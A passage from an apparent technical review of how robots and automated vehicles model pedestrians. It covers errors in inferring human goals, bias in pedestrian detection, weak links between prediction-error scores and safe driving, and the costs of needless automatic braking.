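Bobu and colleagues argue that lengthening the list of objectives is not enough, because even a complex model will not cover everything people care about, and a robot that keeps extending its list risks fitting it too closely to the latest observations. A longer list also makes their check less sensitive. One of the many objectives will often explain a single push fairly well, so the robot may mistake a missing objective for slight noise in the person's movement. Only many varied inputs would then reveal the problem. A household robot can ask for another demonstration, but a car may have only a few seconds with each pedestrian. If the bus stop were right next to A, the pedestrian's steps would fit A well, and the check would raise no alarm until the two routes separated.

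### A feature of the scene that the machine does not know about

Sometimes a machine's model includes the person's goal but omits an obstacle in their way, such as spilled coffee that a pedestrian steps around. In Bajcsy (2022), *Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction*, a robot with $\beta$ fixed at a high value kept to its course and came dangerously close to a pedestrian avoiding such a spill. With $\beta$ fixed at a low value, the robot made large detours. In another example, a robot with $\beta$ fixed at 20 made confident but wrong predictions, and the resulting plan led to a collision.

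A hidden obstacle can lead the machine to infer the wrong goal. Suppose a robot is 90% sure that a person is going to door A, and the only other door it considers is B, further left. The person takes three steps to the left to get round a spill that the robot hasn't detected. Under the robot's model, each step is three times as likely if the person is going to B as if they are going to A. The odds of B against A therefore rise from 1:9 to 27:9, and the robot is now 75% sure of B. It may then move into the space in front of A just as the person turns back towards that door.

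*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) studies the same problem in records of decisions, with healthcare as a main example. If a record leaves out something a doctor could see at the time, a good decision can look like a poor one, and anyone inferring the doctor's aims from the record may be misled. The paper's method looks for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the decisions look optimal. In the robot's case, that change might be adding an obstacle on the floor. This could help engineers find out after an incident what their sensors had missed, although several omissions may explain the same sidestep.

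### A wrong account of how people choose

In the noisily rational model, every departure from the best action is random, so errors roughly cancel out over many observations. Real people also err in consistent ways, which do not cancel out.

A pedestrian is deciding whether to cross through a gap in traffic. Crossing has a 99% chance of gaining 10 units of value and a 1% chance of a frightening near miss, which loses 500 units. The average is 9.9 − 5 = 4.9 in favour of crossing, so a noisily rational model with $\beta = 1$ predicts a 99.3% chance that someone who wants to cross will go. A risk-averse person who counts losses double gets 9.9 − 10 = −0.1 and waits. If the machine's model leaves out risk aversion, its best remaining explanation for the waiting is that the person does not want to cross. The machine will then fail to predict that the person will step out when a slightly safer gap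 opens.

Short-sightedness has a similar effect. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a simulated person on a grid who looks at most four steps ahead and so considers only the nearer of two rewards. When the person goes to that reward, a machine that assumes noisy rationality infers that it is worth nearly as much as the farther one, or more, because a noisily rational person would otherwise have gone to the farther one. This inference can be false. The paper also compared several kinds of irrationality in random decision problems and a driving simulation. When the machine knew the kind of irrationality, it sometimes helped the machine infer what the person wanted. Assuming noisy rationality throughout impaired the machine's inferences much more than the differences between kinds of irrationality did. These results suggest that a machine can understand people who behave irrationally, but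 only if it has the right account of how they behave.

False beliefs are harder to model, because the machine has to estimate what the person thinks is true. Suppose a pedestrian last looked at the road three seconds ago, when a car was 60 metres away. At 50 km/h the car has since covered about 42 metres, so it is now about 18 metres away. The pedestrian steps out, which would be sensible if the car were still 60 metres away. A model that assumes the person knows the car's current position can only explain this as recklessness or noise. People can also be wrong about whether a car will yield. *More Than Irrational* (2025) presents a model in which behaviour that looks irrational comes from imperfect memory, and a way to infer the details of a person's memory from their actions. It assumes that both the person and the machine know how the surroundings work, and by the paper's own account its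 memory model is probably too simple for realistic people.

A model can also be wrong because people change. Most methods assume that a person always follows the same rule, but a visitor to London from a country that drives on the right may look the wrong way before crossing the road on the first day and the correct way a week later. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) develops theory for inferring what people want while they are still learning how to get it.

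### When do small errors do large damage?

No model of human choice will be perfect, so it matters how much a small error distorts the goals a machine infers. Inferring goals from behaviour is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. It represents a person's goals as a *reward function*, which gives a value to each action in each situation.

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove one discouraging result and one encouraging one. They measure the error in the human model by its Kullback-Leibler divergence from the person's true behaviour. The discouraging result applies to actions that vary continuously, such as how far from the kerb a person stops. However small the allowed divergence, and whatever the machine has observed, there is a possible person within that limit whose goal the machine gets badly wrong, with a squared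 error more than half the largest possible.

The proof constructs a person who differs from the model only at the exact actions the machine has observed. Suppose the machine sees a pedestrian stop 1.37 metres from the kerb. People with one unusual goal might strongly prefer to stop at exactly that distance and otherwise behave just as the model predicts. The model is then almost perfect overall, because the distance is so specific, but it is wrong about the only action the machine has seen. Hong and colleagues consider such people unlikely in practice, since their quirks would have to match the actions the machine happened to observe.

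The encouraging theorem rules out such quirks by requiring *strong log-concavity*. Roughly, if a person likes an action less as one of their preferences gets stronger, they must not start to like it more again as that preference gets stronger still. The average squared error in the inferred goal is then at most proportional to the error in the human model:

$$\text{average squared error} \le \frac{2}{c} \times \text{average divergence}$$

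The number $c$ is larger when a change in the person's goal affects their behaviour more sharply. With $c = 2$ and a divergence of 0.01, the average squared error is at most 0.01, so a typical error is about 0.1 or less. With $c = 0.02$, the limit on the squared error rises to 1, which guarantees nothing if the goal is a number between 0 and 1. The condition can fail in ordinary problems, such as a simple navigation task that Hong and colleagues describe. They warn that someone who relies on the guarantee without meeting the condition could get a disastrously wrong answer and not know it.

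The limit for short-sighted people can also be very loose. It depends on the *discount factor*, the fraction of its value that a reward keeps for each step of delay. If the machine assumes a factor of 0.99 and the person uses 0.9, with five possible actions and rewards of at most 1, the theorem guarantees only that the divergence is below 900.

In experiments the errors were much more predictable. Hong and colleagues simulated people on small grids who were short-sighted or overestimated their control over where they moved, and the error in the inferred goal grew steadily with the error in the model. They also recorded ten people playing a spacecraft-landing computer game, and had the machine infer the landing pad's position from how they flew. The players did not allow enough for gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, so a model that assumed near-perfect play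 misjudged the pad's position. The estimate improved as the researchers blended in more of a second model, trained to imitate the players. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the machine had to infer only one number. The blending also moved its model directly towards the right answer, whereas engineers improving a pedestrian model do not know which direction that is.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, draw the more pessimistic conclusion that even very mild misspecification of a human model can lead to very large errors in the inferred goal. They object to measuring those errors by the distance between two sets of numbers. Suppose one person values the pavement at 0.01 and the road at 0, and another values the pavement at 0 and the road at 0.01. The numbers are almost identical, but the two people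 want opposite things. Someone who values the pavement at 100 and the road at 0 wants the same as the first person, although the numbers are far apart. Skalse and Abate instead use a measure that is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all ways of behaving in the same order. They also drop the assumption that only one reward function fits the data best, which they say is false in most real cases. With these changes, they work out exactly which errors in a human model keep the error in the inferred goal below a given limit.

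Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) showed that preferring the simplest explanation is not enough for a machine to learn, from a single set of observations, both what people want and how they choose. A pedestrian who waits at the kerb may be cautious or may not want to cross, and the machine cannot tell which from the waiting alone.

The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Hong and colleagues show that errors can stay proportionate on average if people's behaviour meets certain conditions, while Skalse and Abate ask what is guaranteed for every reward function in a class. For machines that protect people, where they use the goals they infer also matters. A wrong goal can still give good forecasts at the crossing where the machine learned it, because it was fitted to how people behave there, but the same error may make forecasts wrong at a new junction.

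Later theoretical work shows that some errors do less harm. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that if a person's behaviour fits a goal close to their real one, what the machine learns carries over to new settings about as well as the person's own behaviour would. A wrong assumption about how noisy people are changes only the scale of the inferred rewards. If the machine assumes a $\beta$ of 4 and the true value is 2, it infers rewards half as large but in the right order. But the theorem assumes that the machine can represent a nearby goal, so it doesn't apply when that goal is missing, as with the bus stop.

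### People missing from the data

Learned models do not need a list of goals, but what they learn depends on whose movements the developers recorded. In *We Count*, a talk given during the COVID-19 pandemic, Jutta Treviranus describes testing several models in 2015 for guiding automated vehicles through intersections. She tested how they responded to a friend who pushes her wheelchair backwards, "effectively but very erratically". Every model would have driven on and hit her. The developers told Treviranus to come back after the models had learned from more data about people in wheelchairs. When she did, the models chose to run her friend over "with greater confidence".

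In the talk, Treviranus says that the new data had made the models confident that people in wheelchairs move forward. She was more careful in a 2018 article, quoted in *Disability, Bias, and AI* (Whittaker, Alper and colleagues, 2019), where she wrote that she could "only presume" this was the reason. Later versions of the story add details, such as the claim in Moura's *Addressing Disability and Ableist Bias in Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) that the system failed to recognise the friend as a person. Treviranus does not report this as a finding, although she recalls the developers saying that their early models could not yet recognise people in wheelchairs. She names no developer and gives no figures, so her account is an anecdote about simulated decisions and cannot show how common the problem is.

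Her explanation is plausible, though, and a calculation shows how it could work. Suppose a model estimates the chance that a wheelchair will move backwards by counting past cases, after adding one imaginary case in each direction so that neither count starts at zero. After 10 wheelchairs that all moved forwards, the estimate is 1/12, or about 8%. After 1,000, it is about 0.1%. If the machine slows down for a possible backward move only when the estimate is above 1%, it would do so after 10 cases but not after 1,000.

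Whittaker and colleagues conclude that no amount of additional data can solve this problem. That is too strong if the new data include people who travel backwards, but it is partly right. If one wheelchair user in 1,000 travels backwards, a perfectly representative set of recordings would also give an estimate of 0.1%, and the machine would still not slow down. A model that gives more weight to how this particular person is moving would help. Even a constant velocity model, which ignores which way the chair faces, would predict that someone rolling backwards will keep going that way. Its predictions would still be poor for erratic movement, but it would not predict that she will move in the opposite direction.

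Some people are also less likely to get a forecast because the software more often fails to detect them, which is an error of perception rather than prediction. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, tested eight pedestrian detectors on street images and found that on average they missed 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults. At night they missed 63.2% of children and 37.7% of adults. The gap between children and adults was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and image collection. These were research detectors working on single camera images, so the figures are not the miss rates of cars on the road, which can combine many images with lidar and radar.

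Li and colleagues point out that children take up less of the image, and detectors are generally worse at finding small objects, so a shortage of children in the training data may not be the main reason detectors miss them. Which way a person is facing also matters. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, tested eight detectors on about 195,000 images of pedestrians from 31 European cities and found a bias against people seen from the side, which is how a driver usually sees someone crossing the road. Side views were common, making up 31% of the sample, slightly more than views from behind.

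An overall score can hide gaps like these. Li and colleagues labelled the age of 20,115 people, of whom only 591 (about 3%) were children. If the detectors had missed children no more often than adults, the overall miss rate would have fallen only from 24.3% to 23.8%.

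## Do accurate predictions on test data lead to safe behaviour around people?

Researchers usually test a human model on recordings. They give it the first part of a person's path, let it predict the rest, and measure how far the predicted positions are from the actual ones. The standard score is the *average displacement error* (ADE), the mean of those distances:

$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert s_t - s_t^* \rVert$$

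Here $s_t$ is the predicted position at step $t$, $s_t^*$ is the actual position, and $T$ is the number of steps. If a prediction is off by 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 metres at three successive steps, its average displacement error is 0.4 metres.

A low score does not guarantee good decisions, partly because the formula ignores the direction of the error. Suppose a person is walking at 1 m/s towards a point 2 metres away, where a robot is about to cross their path. The robot needs 2.5 seconds to get across and the person will arrive in 2, so the robot should wait. Here are three predictions that get the person's speed wrong, checked once a second for four seconds:

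| Predicted speed | Error at each second | ADE | Predicted arrival | Robot's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 m/s | 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 m | 1.0 m | 1.4 s | Wait |
| 0.6 m/s | 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 m | 1.0 m | 3.3 s | Cross |
| 0.7 m/s | 0.3, 0.6, 0.9, 1.2 m | 0.75 m | 2.9 s | Cross |

For a person walking at 1.0 m/s, predictions of 1.4 and 0.6 m/s have the same error but lead to opposite decisions. The 1.4 m/s prediction places the person too far ahead, and the robot waits, as it should. When the prediction is 0.6 m/s, the predicted position is too far behind, so the robot cuts across in front of the person. It also cuts across when the prediction is 0.7 m/s, even though that prediction has the lowest error of the three.

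Many driving benchmarks use a more generous score. The model outputs several possible paths, often six, and only the one closest to the real path counts. A model can therefore score well with one good path and five bad ones, although a car has to act before it is clear which path is right. *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, reports that the top two entries on a leaderboard for Waymo's driving recordings differed by 0.01 metres on this score. In the robot example, a much larger improvement of 0.25 metres did not change the decision.

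### Five human models in the same robot

Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, tested whether lower prediction error makes a robot better to work alongside. They put 80 participants, two at a time, in a 3.5-metre-square workspace with a robot. Half took part at the University of Michigan with Stretch, a slim 24.5 kg robot, and half at LAAS-CNRS, a laboratory in Toulouse, with a PR2, which is twice as wide and weighs 227 kg. Participants built towers from coloured blocks at small tables around the edge while the robot travelled between the tables and regularly crossed their paths.

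Each pair did the task five times, for about three and a half minutes each time. The robot's controller stayed the same, but the way it predicted people changed:

- **No prediction:** the robot takes no account of people at all.
- **Static:** people stay where they are.
- **Constant velocity:** people keep their current speed and direction.
- **Human Scene Transformer (HST):** a neural network trained on recordings of pedestrians predicts the paths of the people and the robot together.
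- **CoHAN:** a planner works out paths for the robot and the people together, on the assumption that both make room for each other.

Stratton and colleagues class HST and CoHAN as cooperative models, because both allow for people adjusting to the robot. The average displacement errors, for predictions 4.8 seconds ahead, were:

| Human model | Michigan | Toulouse |
|---|---|---|
| Static | 1.44 m | 1.25 m |
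| Constant velocity | 1.15 m | 0.93 m |
| HST | 1.20 m | 1.09 m |
| CoHAN | 1.51 m | 0.95 m |

The researchers expected lower prediction error to bring higher productivity, less workload and less discomfort. They measured team productivity as the average of each person's and the robot's goals reached per second. At both sites, team productivity was lower when error was lower. Error had no significant relationship with the workload or discomfort people reported. When error was lower, people moved more smoothly, and their paths were more direct in Michigan but less direct in Toulouse.

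High error and high productivity could go together even if the predictions had no effect on the work. Someone who works quickly also walks faster, so they cover more distance in 4.8 seconds and a wrong prediction misses them by more. The result therefore doesn't show that accurate predictions made the teams slower, but it does count against the expectation that lower error would bring a visible benefit.

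The robot with no prediction beat both cooperative models on team productivity. The robot's own progress makes up half of the team figure, and a robot that ignores people can head straight for its goal, which may help explain the result. People also moved most smoothly around this robot, and some commented that it seemed more predictable, but they reported more discomfort with it than with HST. Its top speed was 0.3 m/s, less than a quarter of normal walking speed, so people could easily step around it, as they could not with a car that ignored pedestrians. The study measured productivity, movement and impressions rather than collisions, so it gives little direct evidence about injuries.

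Stratton and colleagues suggest two reasons why the scores were such a poor guide. One is the problem in the robot example. When they grouped predictions with nearly equal average displacement error, the errors in predicted speed and directness still varied widely within each group. They point out that underestimating someone's speed can make the robot pass in front of the person and block their way.

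The other reason is that people cooperated less than the models assumed. The researchers measured this with a score called *responsibility*. It is positive when someone moves to avoid a coming collision and negative when they move in a way that makes the collision more direct. It is zero when they do neither, or when no collision is coming.

| Site | Robot's responsibility towards people | People's responsibility towards the robot |
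|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.032 | −0.041 |
| Toulouse | 0.183 | 0.024 |

At both sites, the robot did significantly more than the people to avoid collisions. In Michigan, people on average moved slightly towards a collision, which carried little risk because the robot was slow and gave way.

CoHAN's assumption that people and robots share the effort equally was therefore wrong, and this made its predictions less accurate. In Michigan, where people cooperated least, CoHAN predicted their movements worse than a model that assumed they would stand still. Its error was 0.56 metres lower in Toulouse, while the other models' errors differed by at most 0.22 metres between the sites. Participants in Michigan often ignored the small robot and reached around it to place their blocks, whereas those in Toulouse more often gave way to the large one. The robot's size may explain the difference, but the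 two groups also differed in country and age, so the study cannot separate these possible causes.

Every model in the study was off by more than 0.9 metres on average, in a room 3.5 metres across. The study shows that ranking mediocre predictors by this score is a poor guide to how well a robot will work with people, but it cannot show whether a much more accurate predictor would help.

### Earlier tests with robots and simulated cars

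*From Crowd Motion Prediction to Robot Navigation in Crowds* (Poddar, Mavrogiannis and Srinivasa, 2023) had already found a similar gap with a self-balancing robot that moved at about 0.8 m/s. In a space of 3.6 by 4.5 metres, the researchers compared predicting that people would keep a constant velocity with using S-GAN, a neural network trained on pedestrian recordings. In some trials, three people walked naturally. In others, one person either walked straight ahead without avoiding the robot or crossed the room and suddenly turned back. The researchers measured safety as the smallest distance between the robot and a person, and efficiency as the time the robot took to reach its goal.

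The error was lower when the controller used 20 sampled paths from S-GAN than when it used constant velocity in every condition: 0.26 against 0.39 metres with people walking naturally, 0.28 against 0.33 with the person who did not give way, and 0.35 against 0.46 with the one who turned back. But neither safety nor time to goal differed significantly. With only 10 to 20 trials per model in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. Trials with lower error also tended to be somewhat safer and faster. Poddar and colleagues suggest that S-GAN was still not accurate enough for such a tight space.

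Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, tested eight predictors in a driving simulator with pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles. They ran each one with two planners, the programs that choose the car's movements. Their driving score combined average speed, smoothness and safety. They measured safety by how often the car came within a metre of another road user.

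A predictor's average displacement error on recordings from the simulator had no significant correlation with the driving score of the car using it. The correlation was strong when the error was measured while the car was driving with that predictor. Other road users in a recording follow the same paths whatever the predictor outputs, but during driving, a different prediction can change how the car moves and how the people around it respond. The predictor then has to deal with situations that the recordings do not contain.

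A *distribution shift* is a difference between the situations a model was built or tested on and those it is used in. An *interaction-driven shift* is one the machine causes, because people respond to how it behaves. Tran and colleagues estimated that this kind of shift accounted for 77% of the mismatch between prediction error on recorded data and driving performance with one planner and 70% with the other.

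They also found that a predictor's slowness can cancel out the benefit of its accuracy. Constant velocity took about 1 millisecond to compute, while LaneGCN, a neural network that uses maps, took 24 milliseconds. When the simulator ran in real time with the more sophisticated planner, constant velocity had a driving score of 0.75 and LaneGCN 0.64. When they slowed the simulator thirtyfold to give the software more time, the scores were 0.76 and 0.74.

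A simulation can also test what would happen if predictions were perfect. Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Loop*, replayed 50 recorded scenes in which the car and another road user were on course to reach the same place at nearly the same time. They combined several predictors with two planners. The simple planner used only the most likely prediction, while the contingency planner prepared for several possible futures. These are the shares of scenes in which the car caused a collision:

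| Predictions | Simple planner | Contingency planner |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect (copied from the recording) | 12% | 2% |
| MTR, a large neural network | 12% | 8% |
| MTR-Mini, with 86% fewer parameters | 16% | 2% |
| Simple motion rules that ignore the surroundings | 18% | 4% |

The contingency planner had fewer collisions with crude predictions than the simple planner had with perfect ones. Each collision adds two percentage points to the collision rate, so the smaller differences could be chance. The other road users also could not react to the car. Still, the simple planner caused collisions in six scenes despite perfect predictions, so better predictions alone could not have made it safe.

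The main evidence that better predictions do lead to safer behaviour comes from Waymo. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) compares models of the same design trained with increasing amounts of computation. As their predictions on recordings improved, they also failed less often in simulated driving. The report argues that earlier studies found no such link because they compared models that differed in design, size and training objective. This explanation is reasonable, and it suggests that a developer who improves one model's predictions can expect some benefit in use. But the report counts three things as failures: causing a collision, getting much further than the human driver did, and getting much less far. A model trained to imitate people will naturally do better on the last two, so the combined failure rate is weaker evidence about collisions.

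### When the place or the situation changes

A model that performs well on recordings from one place may do worse somewhere else. The Shifts dataset, which Malinin and colleagues published in 2021, collects real cases of distribution shift, where new data differ from the training data, from several large prediction tasks. Bouzidi and colleagues trained their predictors on Shifts and three other collections of driving data, then tested them on a fifth. Measured by the closest of six predicted paths, the error of their most accurate model rose only from 0.50 to 0.57 metres. In 50 scenes from the fifth collection where paths conflicted, it rose to 0.87 metres.

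The change of situation therefore increased prediction error more than the change of place did, at least after such varied training. Some of that increase may be random variation rather than distribution shift, because people whose paths conflict often have more than one reasonable option. But scenes with conflicting paths are also where a car most needs good predictions.

Such scenes are rare in recordings, and some look harmless. If a driver brakes early for a pedestrian, the recording shows no near miss. In *SafeShift*, Stoler, Navarro and colleagues (2023) look for these hidden dangers by replacing a road user's actual movement with one that continues at constant speed along its lane, as a distracted driver might. They then calculate how dangerous the scene would have been, using measures such as the time left before a collision. They keep the most dangerous scenes out of training and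 use them as a test. A change to their training method reduced the rate of collisions between predicted paths and other road users by 10% on average.

Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, turn this idea into a general method. One function describes each scene by some property, and another uses that description to hold back the scenes at the extreme. The models train on the rest. Because all the scenes come from the same collection, about 45,000 from Waymo's recordings, the researchers can choose which property changes between training and testing. They built three tests:

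- **Irrelevant road users:** they took the 15% of scenes with the most road users who, according to human annotators, did not affect the recording car's behaviour. Then they deleted those road users, which should ideally make no difference to the predictions.
- **Danger:** they held back the 15% of scenes that scored highest on a version of SafeShift's measure, adapted to the recording car's point of view.
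- **Road layout:** they converted each map into a network of connected points, grouped similar networks and held back the most distinctive groups. These turned out to be mostly long, straight roads.

The table shows the average change across five models from familiar scenes to held-back scenes. A "predicted collision" is a predicted path that came within 0.25 metres of another road user's actual path.

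| Test | Displacement error | Predicted collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Random split, no shift | +0.4% | −0.2% |
| Irrelevant road users | +23.8% | −21.9% |
| Danger | +13.6% | +25.6% |
| Road layout | +12.7% | −5.4% |

In the dangerous scenes, predicted collisions increased almost twice as much as displacement error, the usual score, so a developer who tracked only that score would underestimate the problem. The increase in error after the deletions suggests that the models relied partly on road users who should not have affected their predictions, although the affected scenes were unusually crowded. Deleting so many road users also left fewer to collide with, which probably helps explain the fall in predicted collisions. The 5.4% fall on unfamiliar road layouts may be due to chance, because the researchers trained each model only once per test and one model's collision figure changed by 7%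 even with the random split.

Wayformer, the most accurate network in the dangerous scenes, missed the final position by 2.4 metres on average, and 6.6% of its predictions involved a collision. AutoBot, a smaller network, missed by 3.3 metres, but only 3.2% of its predictions involved a collision. Ranking models by predicted collisions instead could mislead, because a prediction can avoid everyone else's path by being badly wrong. A basic model with no information about the road or other road users missed by 11.3 metres, yet 5.3% of its predictions involved a collision, a lower share than Wayformer's.

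Navarro and colleagues do not report results for pedestrians separately, so the size of these effects for them is unknown. Their tests can reveal weaknesses before a machine goes into use, whereas *Forecasting the Past* (2026) deals with detecting a shift from the predictions themselves.

### Would better measures solve the problem?

One reply is that researchers have been using the wrong score. A *task-aware* measure weights each error by how much it affects what the machine does. Tran and colleagues describe two such measures. Planning KL Divergence, originally designed for testing object detection, compares the plan a car makes from its software's output with the plan it would make from the correct information. CAPO, a control-aware measure, gives more weight to errors about road users who influence the car's behaviour more.

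In the robot example, a measure that compares plans would give the 1.4 m/s prediction an error of zero, because the robot waits, as it would with the correct speed. The predictions of 0.6 and 0.7 m/s would score badly, because they change the decision from waiting to crossing.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, provide some evidence that such measures work better. They looked at the path a car plans for itself rather than its predictions of other people. The traditional score is the distance between the planned path and the one a human driver took. A newer score, from a benchmark called NAVSIM, checks what would happen if the car followed its plan:

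$$\text{score} = \text{no collision} \times \text{stays on road} \times \frac{5 \times \text{time to collision} + 2 \times \text{comfort} + 5 \times \text{progress}}{12}$$

The first two terms multiply the rest of the score, so a plan that causes a collision can score zero no matter how closely it follows the human driver's path.

The researchers used rank correlation to compare both scores with results from a simulator where other road users react to the car. A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when they are exactly opposite. For distance from the human path, where lower is better, perfect agreement would be −1. The correlation was −0.36 across seven systems, too weak to distinguish from chance. For the NAVSIM score, it was 0.90 across eight systems. UniAD stayed closest to the human path but had the second-worst driving score. *LaWanle* (2026) reports that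 UniAD collided in 89% of runs in another benchmark, where a stopped, oncoming or crossing vehicle was in the way.

But the correlation of 0.90 is with a driving score that measures more than safety, since the simulator also penalises slow driving. The progress part of the NAVSIM score predicted the results much better (0.83) than the collision part did (0.45). SafeDrive, the system with the best collision score, came only fifth out of eight because it drove too cautiously. All eight systems had collision scores of at least 97.8 out of 100, which left little difference for the comparison to detect. A developer who wants to protect pedestrians would need to examine the collision results separately, in scenes hard enough to show differences between the systems.

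A better measure of prediction errors on recordings also cannot show how people will respond to the machine. In an experiment by Tran and colleagues, improving the measure helped, but letting other road users respond helped far more. Counting only errors about road users who might affect the car's plan improved the correlation with driving performance by 0.17 with one planner and 0.20 with the other. Measuring errors while the car was driving and others could react improved it by 0.77 and 1.16.

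A driving network can perform well in a simulator and still make bad predictions. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to read a driving network's predictions of nearby vehicles' movements from its internal signals. Networks that drove well overall often failed to predict the critical vehicle's movement in time when a collision was close. When the researchers replaced these mistaken predictions with correct ones inside the network, its planned path became safer. This suggests that accurate predictions matter for safety when they concern the right road user and come early enough to change the plan. The evidence is indirect because the researchers read the safer plans from the networks' internal signals rather than from new drives, and they studied vehicles, not pedestrians.

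## What harm do needless interventions do?

In the pedestrian crashes in Tempe and San Francisco, the cars braked too late or too little. A machine can also make the opposite error and intervene when there is no danger. Because real danger is rare, these false alarms can far outnumber the needed interventions, even when the machine seldom errs.

Suppose a car has 10,000 encounters with pedestrians, and one of them is dangerous. Its software catches 99% of dangers and brakes needlessly in 0.1% of safe encounters. On average it then brakes for 0.99 real dangers and makes about 10 false alarms, so the share of its interventions that are needless is

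$$\frac{9{,}999 \times 0.001}{9{,}999 \times 0.001 + 1 \times 0.99} \approx 91\%.$$

So many interventions are needless because the *base rate* of danger, the share of encounters that are dangerous, is low. If one encounter in 100 were dangerous, only 9% of the same software's interventions would be needless.

A system like this can still be well worth having. If a needless intervention does 1 unit of harm and a needed one prevents 99, as in the earlier example with a threshold of 1%, the software prevents about 98 units of harm over the 10,000 encounters and causes 10. The harm it causes would equal the harm it prevents only at about 98 false alarms, when 99% of its interventions would be needless.

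A wrong model of human behaviour can easily make the system waste more than it saves. Suppose 500 of the encounters are with people standing at the kerb, and only one person in 100,000 steps out in front of a car. If the model estimates the chance at 2%, the car brakes for all 500. False alarms rise from 10 to about 510, and the system wastes five times as much as it saves.

### Investigations of needless braking

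*Automatic emergency braking* (AEB) applies a car's brakes when its software concludes that a collision is imminent. In 2022, NHTSA began investigating reports that some Honda Accords and CR-Vs braked with no imminent hazard (NHTSA, 2022). This is dangerous because the driver behind has no reason to expect a sudden stop. When NHTSA widened the investigation in April 2024, it listed 1,294 complaint numbers and counted 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that might relate to the alleged defect (NHTSA, 2024).

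A separate investigation covers about 295,000 Honda Insights and Passports. After removing duplicates, NHTSA counted 475 reports from owners, or about one for every 620 vehicles. The reports include three crashes and eight injuries, but no deaths. Many owners never report a fault, and some may report braking that was justified, so the rate does not measure how often the cars brake needlessly.

Honda disputed some of the complaints, telling NHTSA that some customers might not have understood the system and its limits, according to TFLcar's *NHTSA Intensifies Investigation Into Honda Insight, Passport Over Automatic Braking System Problem*. Dealers' technicians could not reproduce the braking and told owners that it was "normal AEB operation". Both sides could be right about some of the events, because a car can brake as its engineers intended and still brake for something harmless if its rule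 for judging danger is wrong.

Honda has since changed the software for the older Accords and CR-Vs. Blank (2026) says in *Product Update*, a notice to Honda's dealers, that programming issues may cause unexpected deceleration in certain 2018–2020 Accords and 2017–2019 CR-Vs. But NHTSA has not always concluded that unexpected braking is a serious hazard. In July 2026 it closed an investigation of 695,000 Teslas because the demonstrated hazard was low, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

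Needless braking does not always involve a model of human behaviour. vindecoder.site's *NHTSA ODI #11721817* (2026) reproduces an Accord owner's complaint that the car brakes suddenly at two places in town where a bridge casts a dark shadow on the road, and that the car behind once nearly hit it. If the owner's unverified account is right, the software mistook a shadow for an obstacle, which is a perception error. The investigations are therefore evidence of the harm needless braking can do, but not of how often wrong predictions of people cause it.

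### When another driver hits a car that is giving way

A driverless taxi that gives way to pedestrians can also get hit from behind, but such a crash is not necessarily the result of a false alarm. Suppose the taxi brakes for a woman at the kerb and a driver following too closely runs into it. The braking was needed if she was about to step out, but it was a false alarm if she was waiting for a bus.

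The driver behind may be legally at fault in both cases, because drivers must leave enough room to stop. Legal fault therefore doesn't show whether the taxi should have braked. An investigator would need the taxi's forecast and a record of what the woman did. Even these may not be enough, since she might have stayed on the kerb only because she was unsure what the taxi would do. The taxi may also have been right to slow down but wrong to brake so hard.

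### Drivers who ignore warnings or switch systems off

False alarms can also make later interventions less effective when they are needed. If 91% of a car's warnings are false, there is a 39% chance that the first ten a driver hears are all false ($0.91^{10} \approx 0.39$). That driver has some reason to ignore the eleventh, but it still has a 9% chance of being real, well above the 1% threshold in the example.

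A driver who switches a system off loses its needed interventions along with the needless ones. Suppose a sensitive setting catches 99% of dangers but annoys 15% of drivers so much that they switch the system off. Across all drivers, it protects against 0.99 × 0.85, or 84%, of dangers. If a less sensitive setting catches 92% and leads 3% of drivers to switch the system off, it protects against 89%, which is more overall even though it misses more dangers in each car that uses it.

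These shares are invented, and real ones differ between features. The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers and NHTSA pool their data, cites earlier research showing that drivers use lane-keeping systems less than other assistance features. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) suggests that low use reduces the measured benefit of these systems, and that better performance would probably make drivers more willing to keep them on. PARTS had no data on whether any feature was on at the time of a crash. (Drivers can also make the opposite mistake and rely on a system too much.)

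### How many crashes does automatic braking prevent?

PARTS has the largest US field data on automatic braking. Its researchers linked equipment records for 98 million vehicles, from model years 2015 to 2023, to police reports of crashes in 16 states. They could not simply count crashes, because they did not know how far each car had been driven. Instead, they used *quasi-induced exposure*, which compares crashes that the system should prevent with crashes that it should not affect. For the second kind they chose crashes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind. Before statistical adjustments, the estimate is

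$$\text{reduction} = 1 - \frac{\text{relevant crashes}/\text{control crashes, with the system}}{\text{relevant crashes}/\text{control crashes, without it}}.$$

If cars with AEB run into the vehicle ahead 50 times for every 100 times they get hit from behind, and cars without it do so 100 times for every 100, the estimated reduction is 50%. These are the actual results:

| System and crash type | Severity | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
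|---|---|---|---|
| AEB, hitting a vehicle ahead | All crashes | 49.1% | 48.5 to 49.7% |
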